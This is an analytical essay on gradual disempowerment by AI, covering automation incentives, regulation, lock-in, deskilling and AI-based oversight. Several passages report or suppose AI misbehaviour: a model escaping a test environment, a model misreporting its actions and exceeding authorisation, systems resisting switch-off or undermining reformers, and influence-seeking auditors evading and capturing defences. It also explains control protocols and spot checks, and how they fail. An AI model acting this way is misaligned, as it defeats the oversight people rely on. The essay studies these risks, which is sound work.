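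These results come from a model that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not test against data. The trap disappears if dismissed workers quickly find equally good jobs. Firms in the model also choose only once, whereas real firms compete for years and can retaliate. If A switches and B follows a year later, A gains $3 million in the first year and loses $3 million every year after. A would do better to hold back if it values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. This restraint works only if B can see what A is doing, and it gets harder to maintain as the number of firms grows.

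Rival states face a similar choice about military AI. A state that lets AI make faster decisions gains an advantage if its rival waits, and avoids falling behind if its rival does the same. If both do it, neither is ahead and both have less control over their forces.

### An enforced rule, and a firm outside it

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the cost a firm imposes on its rivals, which is $6 million in the example. A firm that switches alone then earns 23 − 6 = $17 million, less than the $20 million it would earn by keeping its workers. If its rival has already switched, it earns $11 million by switching too and $14 million by keeping its workers. Both firms therefore keep their workers and pay no tax. The government does not need to set the figure exactly, since any tax above $3 million would have the same effect here.

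Other policies are less effective in the model. A universal basic income supports people who lose their jobs but does not change each firm's incentive to automate. Retraining workers or giving them shares in the firm weakens the incentive without removing it. A voluntary agreement fails because each firm still gains by breaking it.

The tax also has to reach every important competitor. Suppose a third identical firm, C, operates in a country without the tax. Each switch still removes $12 million of spending, but three firms now share the loss, at $4 million each. If only C switches, it earns 20 + 9 − 4 = $25 million, while A and B earn $16 million each. Without the tax, all three would switch and earn $17 million each. A and B are therefore worse off under the tax and have a good reason to lobby for its repeal.

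Members of the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders by restricting trade with them. That would be harder with AI. An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but nobody can reliably tell from a design or a legal opinion how much of the work a person did.

### Rivals and lobbyists

Clarke lists five mechanisms that could lock in AI systems that pursue proxies, the first of which is collective action problems like this one. Clarke points out that a police chief who recognised that policing software was biased might keep it anyway, because giving it up would probably increase reported crime, which would be bad for the chief's career.

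In the colonisation of New Zealand, where the stakes were much higher, Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. The Musket Wars devastated tribes that did not get guns, so each tribe had a strong reason to trade even if its leaders distrusted the buyers. But the sales let more settlers come, and the settlers gained influence at the expense of all the tribes. According to Clarke, the British bought over 30% of the country in 1848 for about NZ$225,000 in today's money.

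Clarke's second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which those who profit from a technology gain influence over its regulators. Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules after the misuse of its platform in the 2016 election. Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union over about a decade. These sums show how much the companies thought was at stake, but not how much the lobbying changed, and the EU passed climate laws in spite of it.

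Neither collective action problems nor regulatory capture makes a harm permanent on its own. Clarke relies on other mechanisms, such as dependence on AI, to explain why people might never recover their influence. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, thought that collective action problems and regulatory capture mattered less than dependence on AI and resistance by the AI systems themselves. But a delay could still be fatal if the harm became irreversible before the delay ended.

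### When the checks weaken together

Governments usually restrain companies, while voters and the press restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these checks together, leaving the state and the public less able to correct an economy that had stopped serving people. A firm that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, and that influence can be harmful as easily as helpful.

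A remedy in one area may also weaken people's position in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty but gives the government power over its citizens, because they need its payments and it no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a state that censored AI-generated propaganda to protect its citizens would gain more control over what they read.

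These pressures can arise without anyone planning them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and that governments want the economic and military benefits of leading in AI. Some people are also trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI, for their own reasons.

The history of tobacco supports only part of this argument. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades, but doctors, courts and legislators eventually restricted the companies while they were still rich. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people ran all of those institutions, and that AI might run them in future. For now, their claim that the checks will fail together is a prediction. Wealthy industries had political influence long before AI, and the argument depends on AI increasing that influence faster than it helps their opponents.

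AI companies also disagree with one another. In 2025, some members of the US Congress tried to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly opposed the attempt, as he recalls in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Industry lobbying did not decide that vote, but the debate about overriding state laws has continued.

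A company that favours regulation may still want to write it. In October 2026, AI safety advocates objected to a bill that Anthropic had drafted, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They could respond only because somebody had leaked the draft. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

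### What organised resistance has achieved

Defenders of the adaptation argument can accept that these pressures are real and reply that societies have often overcome them by law or treaty, as with London's smoke and CFCs. Workers threatened by new machines have also organised, without waiting for a government to help. Jedlička cites three examples, with very different results.

The Luddites achieved the least. Some employers in Nottinghamshire raised wages for a time after workers broke their machines. But the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected areas, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and mechanisation continued.

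The farm workers in the Swing Riots did better, although the authorities hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Many farmers stopped using threshing machines, and the machines did not return to some areas for years. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whose work Jedlička cites, judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Labour was so cheap that the machines had saved many farmers little money, so those farmers lost little by giving them up. In the example's terms, *s* was small. Workers who oppose AI will often face employers with much more to gain.

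American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won enforceable limits on AI. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from treating AI-written text as source material to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when material they supplied was AI-generated. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed, and the contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

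The contract worked like the tax in the example because it applied to all the major studios, so accepting it put none at a disadvantage to the others. It did not bind people who make online videos outside the union system, though they compete for the same viewers. The writers also had a stronger bargaining position than many other workers, since a single union represented most of the people who could do the work.

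Jedlička suggests that employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who earn a living from AI could form a bloc with the industry's owners to defend it against future resistance. He thinks current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

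### Laws that require disclosure and laws that limit delegation

American states have passed several laws on the most powerful AI systems, but the best known mainly require companies to disclose information. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

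None of these requirements stops a company or government office from handing a decision to AI, and the penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. A company would probably pay more than that to avoid falling behind a rival.

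Disclosure can still help people act together. Firms are more likely to keep an agreement if they can check whether their rivals are keeping it, and legislators need to know what is happening before they can decide what to restrict. But the reports concern safety incidents and dangerous capabilities, so they would not show that managers across the economy had stopped making important decisions.

Some laws limit delegation to AI, mostly in medicine. Since 2025, California has prohibited health insurers from relying on AI alone to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to make the decision. Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy in the same year. These laws apply to every competitor in the state, so an insurer that keeps its doctors does not lose business to one that dismisses them. They also had organised support. The California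 Medical Association sponsored the insurance law, which shows that an interest group can protect human judgement as well as undermine it. Few of the managers and clerks who might lose influence to AI have a professional body as strong as the doctors' association.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much tougher restrictions in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Either measure would mainly limit what companies build. Other organisations could still delegate decisions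 to any system that remained legal, and gradual disempowerment does not require superintelligence.

An American ban would also leave foreign developers in the position of firm C. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

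Waiting for other countries makes sense if a country that acts alone will only lose business. But it also lets the slowest government set the timetable, and governments talked for 13 years before agreeing even to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. G20 agreements are not legally binding, so the compact would need national laws behind it. The White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, are one sign of cooperation, but a hotline is another form of disclosure.

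### Companies that slow down alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main justification was a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.

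Anthropic had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it did not. In a statement quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if "competitors are blazing ahead". The replacement policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), moves from a limit towards disclosure, relying heavily on published risk reports and outside review.

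This is good evidence that competition can lead a company to abandon a restraint even when its leaders believe in the danger. It is weaker evidence that the company had no choice, because a company that simply wanted to continue would also say its rivals had forced it to.

Events later in 2026 suggest that developers had more freedom than the February decision implied. In August, Heath (2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from a restricted test environment. In September, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes misreported its actions or went beyond what users had authorised, according to 吕 (2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei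 called this a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic and OpenAI kept competing. Anthropic launched a new model the day news broke that OpenAI had cancelled a release. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies had released cheaper models within hours of each other a week earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement could be difficult.

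Amodei argues that competition can also reward restraint. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-firm example, a firm would keep its workers if doing so attracted customers or staff worth more than $3 million a year. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic leads a race towards superintelligence to influence how others run it, and that the standards it is setting are still far too low.

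Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, so investors did not obviously punish it. But rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with safety.

Amodei now wants the law to require all developers to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei thinks even 14 days is enough to prevent the fastest form of self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends. The difference between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much more restraint a company will accept when its rivals have to accept it too.

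## Dependence and lock-in

Even a remedy that binds every competitor can come too late. Premise 5 of the adaptation argument is that remedies will arrive before the point of irreversibility. The main reason to doubt it is lock-in, a state that persists because leaving it has become too difficult or impossible, whether or not anyone still prefers it. Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s, mostly in cases with much lower stakes than AI, such as keyboards and railways.

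### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where many people get cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first some choose the left and some the right, but once one side is clearly ahead, everyone else has a strong reason to join it. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first day, might decide which side wins. Paying individual drivers to change sides afterwards would achieve little, because anyone who switched would be driving into oncoming traffic.

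The driving example has increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes an option more attractive to the next person. Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally large groups of customers, who arrive in random order. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces a version with numbers. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier customers who chose each technology, the payoffs are:

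| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who prefer A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Customers who prefer B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first, everyone chooses the technology they prefer, so the lead wanders like a running count of heads minus tails. It passes 20 in one direction or the other after about 440 customers on average, and until then nobody can predict which technology will win. Once A is more than 20 customers ahead, 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, so even people who prefer B choose A, and A's lead grows with every new customer. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge the winner, which may be the worse technology.

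If A is AI judgement and B is human judgement, the pull towards A could be stronger than in Arthur's model, because his losing technology only stops improving, whereas people may get worse at work they no longer do. People may even stop learning the work before AI can replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". For example, students who expect AI to read X-rays may not train as radiologists, and the resulting shortage would give hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

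### The QWERTY keyboard

Skills can lock people in even when the machines are easy to change. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. Other designs soon solved the jamming problem, and the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. But when touch typing appeared later that decade, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had.

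Rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain. By the 1980s, one Apple computer had a switch that converted its keyboard to the Dvorak layout, which its supporters considered much faster. The conversion was free, but users still had to relearn how to type.

David attributes this lock-in to three conditions: the parts of the system had to fit together, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and the investment in typing skills was hard to undo. He also cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

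The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims were dubious, and cited studies that put the Dvorak layout's advantage at no more than 2–6%. Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10% by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

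Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, make a broader objection. Early choices often constrain later ones, but many do no harm, and others look bad only in hindsight. A choice is an avoidable mistake only if people knew of a better option, could have switched to it at a worthwhile cost, and didn't. They expect such mistakes to be rare because people can make money by correcting them. For example, the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost to early customers and recover the loss later. That works for video recorders, but nobody owns human influence over the economy, so nobody stands to profit by subsidising it.

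Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example of harmful lock-in than QWERTY. Puffert reports an estimate that replacing them with larger ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries and other private owners had legal rights to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. The wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War. Much of the difficulty of replacing them had come from ownership rules, which Parliament could change.

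### When reversal stops paying

Delay alone can produce lock-in. Suppose that ending a harmful dependence on AI would bring a benefit of 50 and cost 20 today, but that the cost grows by 15% a year as people lose skills and connect more of their work to it.

| Years from now | Cost of reversal | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 30.4 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 53.2 | −3.2 |
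| 10 | 80.9 | −30.9 |

If the cost of reversal starts at 20 and grows 15% a year, it reaches 50 after ln(50 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(1.15), or about 6.6 years. After that, reversal costs more than it is worth, even though the harm has not lessened and nobody chose to keep it.

Under Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning, keeping the systems in year 7 is not a mistake, because every available alternative is worse. Whether people made a mistake earlier depends on what they knew. If they understood the harm in year 3, they gave up a gain of almost 20. If they discovered it in year 8, they never had an opportunity they knew was worth taking. The efficiency of their final choice doesn't make them better off in either case.

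Reversal in year 7 would still be possible. A society could pay 53 to remove a harm of 50 if it cared about things this calculation leaves out. If reversal would prevent a catastrophe, its benefit might be 5,000, and the cost would take about 40 years to reach that. This supports the adaptation argument, which concerns only catastrophic harm. But people would have to recognise how much was at stake, and those who paid for the reversal might not be those who benefited.

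### Dependence, lost skills and opposition

Giving up AI systems could itself be catastrophic if they ran the food supply or the power grid. Clarke asks what people would do if research suggested that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. They would probably study ways to modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but would be unlikely to give up electricity. Doing so could destabilise society and make war more likely, so refusing might even be sensible.

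Lost skills would also make AI harder to give up. Clarke expects that if AI did the work of most doctors and lawyers, societies would close medical and law schools to save money. To recover, they would have to train new teachers before they could train enough doctors.

Dependence and deskilling make it hard for people to take back influence from AI systems, and opposition from those systems could make it impossible. A system whose task is to maximise people's reported sense of security would score worse if they switched it off, so it would have an incentive to prevent that. Its options depend on how general it is. In Clarke's example, a police system that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system might divide its opponents' attention, cut funding for research into better AI or undermine the leaders of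 a reform movement.

Rohin Shah thought that by the time AI was replacing whole institutions, it would probably be far too late to act. On that view, people need to correct course while AI is still replacing individual workers, when opposition from AI would probably also be weaker.

### Evidence that people lose skills

Researchers have begun to measure deskilling in colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which AI can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen as the camera moves. Randomised trials have consistently found that the AI helps doctors detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review. It is less clear whether finding more of the smallest growths saves lives.

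A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI use caused the whole fall, doctors who had become used to it would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients for every 1,000 they examined without it.

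*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review that reports these figures, points out that the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. Differences between patients, seasonal variation or some other trend might explain part of the fall. The study also covered only one country and a short period. It does not show that AI made care worse overall, because it measured only examinations done without AI. The possible loss of skill matters most if the AI fails or a hospital stops using it, so it could make reversal harder.

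This was the only study the review found with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since published a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, involving doctors with different levels of experience. Experience matters because a trainee who always has AI help may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor could lose.

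In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a large experiment on mathematics lessons in a Turkish high school. Compared with students who had never used a chatbot, those who practised with an ordinary one solved 48% more of the practice problems but scored 17% worse in a later exam without it. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. They did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as the students who had never used a chatbot, so the loss of learning depended on the design of the tool.

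Some skills also seem to last longer than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures, tasks that require thought and attention. If this pattern holds more generally, the skills people need to oversee AI may fade sooner than the skills they need to operate equipment.

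### Farming as a precedent

Clarke also cites historical evidence of lock-in, while warning that such precedents are far from decisive. One is the spread of farming, which arguably made life worse for thousands of years by causing epidemics, heavier labour and malnutrition. Farming communities grew larger than their foraging neighbours and displaced them. After some generations, the farmers had lost some foraging skills and were too numerous to live on wild food.

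Archaeological evidence partly supports this account. Many studies in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, found more signs of disease and poor nutrition in the skeletons of early farmers than in those of foragers. But these signs are hard to interpret, because some diseases leave marks on bones only if the person survives for a while. Samuel Bowles, whom Clarke cites on the military advantages of farmers, estimated in 2011 how much food farming and foraging produced per hour of work. He found no evidence that the first farmers did better than foragers, and suggested that farming might have spread because it supported population growth and military strength.

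The claim that farmers could not turn back is less certain. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in much of Britain largely stopped growing cereals several centuries after they started. In their account, people relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts until cereal farming returned more than a thousand years later. Other archaeologists dispute how widespread the change was, and people who kept livestock had not gone back to pure foraging. The population had probably also fallen, which would have made the change easier.

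Farming resembles AI in that groups may have had to adopt it to keep up with their rivals, and then lost some of their ability to live without it. But people still ran the farms, and over thousands of years they reduced many of the harms of farming through better crops, transport and medicine, without giving it up. Countries likewise phased out leaded petrol while keeping cars. A society that depends on AI might similarly improve its AI systems instead of abandoning them. This would work for many harms, such as biased loan decisions, but it would not fix gradual disempowerment if people no longer had the power to demand improvements.

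### New Zealand as a precedent

Clarke's other precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand, where the British opposed Māori attempts to keep or regain influence. Once settlers were established, the British broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land under an 1863 law and fought a series of wars.

Many Māori recognised the danger and organised against it. In 1858, when Māori still owned most of the North Island, several tribes there chose a king, partly to stop further land sales. In 1863 the governor, George Grey, sent an army into Waikato, the centre of the king's support. James Belich argued in *The New Zealand Wars* (1986) that Māori fought much more effectively than earlier historians had recognised. But most of their fighters also had to grow food, and they faced a professional army of more than 10,000 that could stay on campaign.

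Māori also lost land through the law. From 1865, the Native Land Court converted shared tribal ownership into individual titles, so people could buy land without the whole tribe's consent. Settlers gained far more land this way than through confiscation. By about 1860, immigration and introduced diseases had already left Māori a minority in their own country.

Some of the losses were partly reversed, but very slowly. Ngāi Tahu, the tribe that sold much of the South Island in 1848, soon complained that the government had broken its promises about the sale. In 1998 the tribe received an apology and a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of the value of the land.

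New Zealand is a worrying precedent for the adaptation argument because Māori met much of its second and third premises. They saw the harm and acted together, but by then their opponents were too strong. The comparison with AI is closest for Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which would also cooperate until they no longer needed to. It fits gradual disempowerment less well, because that requires no hostile AI. The British arrived with their own government and army, whereas companies build AI systems and can still switch them off. Forgetting how to live without British goods was not the main reason Māori lost, so their defeat is evidence about facing a hostile opponent but provides little evidence about dependence or deskilling.

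### A simulation of irreversible decline

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, uses a simulation to estimate when dependence would become irreversible. It tracks an institution's capacity, meaning people's ability to question and change what AI recommends. In a simplified form of its main equation,

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*),

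where *D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, and *U* is 1 if they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Capacity thus falls by 17% a year if they delegate everything and never use it.

Without safeguards, capacity falls below the point of recovery after about 18 years. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for the most important problems together extend this to about 25 years. Sahoo concludes that such measures delay the outcome but do not change it.

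That conclusion follows from the equation, which has no term for training, recruitment or learning, so capacity can never rise. At a loss of 17% a year, capacity would reach a tenth of its original level in about 12 years. A safeguard that cut the annual loss to 8% would delay this to about 28 years. A training programme that restored as much capacity as people lost each year would prevent the decline altogether.

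Sahoo reports a recovery under a much larger package of reforms, including protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people make some important decisions themselves. The printed equation cannot produce that recovery, so the result must depend on an assumption the equation omits. Changing the rates of loss moves the point of irreversibility to between 8 and 50 years from the start, but does not test whether institutions can rebuild their skills.

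The historical evidence in the paper is also inconclusive. By Sahoo's classification, US federal spending on prevention fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. This may be because institutions lost the capacity to do this work or because politicians changed their priorities. People made these budget decisions, so the figures cannot show what happens when people delegate such decisions to AI.

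### Leaving an entrenched technology

Defenders of the adaptation argument can reply that dependence makes change expensive rather than impossible, and that societies have often paid to escape it. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in September 1967, even though voters had rejected the idea by a large majority in 1955. Paying drivers to switch one at a time would have been as useless as on Arthur's island, but a government could make everyone switch together.

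Railways have also escaped old standards. By the 1870s, North America had six widely used track gauges, or distances between the rails. Companies then cooperated to standardise them, and in 1886 workers converted more than 11,000 miles of track in the American South in about two days. But cost has stopped other countries, including Spain, where converting the unusual gauge would have cost an estimated $5 billion, according to Puffert. Wherever railways agreed on a common gauge, they chose one of the earliest, even though many engineers would have preferred a wider one.

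Sweden and the American railways moved to systems that already worked elsewhere. A society that wanted to depend less on AI would likewise need a working alternative, which for many tasks means people who still have the skills. Regular practice can maintain those skills. In 2015, for example, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI, although those patients might lose some of its benefits.

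In the reversal example, suppose that keeping skills in practice costs 1 a year and slows the annual growth of the reversal cost from 15% to 5%. Reversal would remain worthwhile for about 19 years instead of 6.6. After 6.6 years, reversal would cost about 28 and society would have spent about 7 on practice, for a total of 35 instead of 50. If society never needed reversal, the practice would look like a waste of money, so competitive firms might skip it unless a rule required it of all of them.

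A rule requiring people to keep practising their skills would be easier to introduce early. Jedlička expects early technical and legal choices about AI to have lasting effects on later systems. Path dependence could therefore also protect human skills, if professional training and equipment developed around such a rule.

Preserving skills may not be enough if the amount of work has grown. If AI allowed a hospital to examine five times as many patients with the same staff, doctors who had lost none of their skill would still have to turn away four patients in five when the system failed.

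## Using AI to respond to AI

The hospital could also buy a second AI system to catch the first one's mistakes and take over when it fails. Premise 4 of the adaptation argument is that remedies work, and many remedies people now propose use AI. Machine learning already sorts spam from legitimate email. Bernardi and colleagues list AI-enhanced cyber defence among the ways to protect critical infrastructure, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest using AI to predict cyberattacks and monitor biological threats.

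The hope is that AI will speed up finding a risk, choosing a response and carrying it out. Suppose a society would need 8 years to detect a harm, 4 to decide what to do and 8 to implement the decision, for a total of 20 years. If AI made detection and implementation ten times as fast but people still took 4 years to decide, the response would take 0.8 + 4 + 0.8 = 5.6 years.

That might still be too slow, because AI can also speed up the harm. If the harm would have become irreversible after 25 years without AI, the original response would have arrived in time. But if AI cut that to 5 years, even the faster response would arrive too late. Speed also helps only if the automated defences do what their owners want.

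### Christiano's immune-system argument

Christiano doubts that they will. In *What failure looks like*, he uses the term "immune systems" for attempts to suppress influence-seeking AI, and argues that they will become vulnerable to the problem they are meant to solve. The argument has six steps:

1. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well in order to get it.
2. To suppress such systems, defenders need to understand them better than the systems understand the defenders' tests.
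3. People lose this advantage as AI becomes more sophisticated than they are.
4. People therefore have to automate the defence.
5. If machine learning plays a large part in the defence, training can make the defenders seek influence too.
6. Influence-seeking systems that can outthink the defenders will avoid detection, and may take control of the defences.

A bank might use one AI system to approve loans and another to audit the approvals. If the bank's managers can't follow the auditor's reasoning, they have to judge it by whether its reports seem sensible. An influence-seeking auditor would pass that test by writing sensible reports. It would also have access to every loan file and the authority to clear the first system of suspicion, so it could be worse than having no auditor.

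The argument depends on step 1, which is uncertain, but automated defenders can fail even if they don't seek influence. If the bank rewarded its auditor for reducing complaints, the auditor might learn to discourage people from complaining.

### Where the argument can be blocked

Step 2 is easier than it sounds, because defenders can have an advantage without being cleverer. An accountant can catch a cleverer embezzler by checking bank statements that the embezzler cannot alter. Similarly, people who oversee an AI system can run it thousands of times, erase its memory between runs and compare the results.

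They can also set AI systems against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a story. The human judges had not read the story, but they could see which quotations from it were genuine, and each debater had a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This is encouraging, but a debate about whether people are losing influence over the economy could not be settled by checking a text.

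Narrow tools can block step 5. A program that checks a mathematical proof line by line does not seek influence, and if people write its rules by hand, no training process can give it other goals. Arguments from a much more intelligent system cannot make it accept a false step. A fixed limit on bank transfers works similarly. But such tools only work where people can define a fault exactly, and a clever system may find a harmful action that the definition leaves out.

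A less capable AI model is a compromise between a narrow tool and a powerful defender. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, tested safeguards for a powerful model that might be working against its owners. GPT-4 wrote programs, some with hidden flaws, and the weaker GPT-3.5 identified suspicious ones or rewrote them. People could inspect only a few of the programs. The best combinations of these methods did substantially better than simpler safeguards. It is less clear how well a weak model could supervise a far more capable one.

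Human spot checks don't require a trusted AI. Suppose people review a random 1% of a system's decisions. If the system misbehaves in 300 decisions overall, the chance of reviewing at least one of those is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If reviewers recognise only a tenth of the misbehaviour they see, the system can misbehave about 3,000 times before the chance of catching it reaches 95%. If a single decision could cause a disaster, a 1% check would probably miss it.

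Spot checks work better against slow harms made up of many small wrongs than against sudden harms. They would do little against gradual disempowerment, where each decision may be reasonable on its own.

As another precaution, Christiano suggests not training a complex system as a single unit, so that people can understand its parts. He thinks this may stop influence-seeking from emerging. If it emerges anyway, he expects it to have more opportunities to spread in a world of many interacting systems.

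### Checkers that fail together

A company could also buy its AI systems from one developer and the systems that check them from others. If one developer's training went wrong, the other developers' training might not have. How much this helps depends on how much the checkers' mistakes differ from those of the systems they check.

Suppose that three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they miss 10% together, and the second and third checkers are useless. For cases in between, suppose that the checkers behave like a single checker for a share *c* of faults and independently for the rest. The share that all three miss is then

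0.1*c* + 0.001(1 − *c*).

| Share of faults for which they behave as one (*c*) | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of using several checkers. With an overlap *c* of 0.1, three checkers miss about 11 times as many faults as three independent checkers would, and a hundred checkers would still miss 1% of faults.

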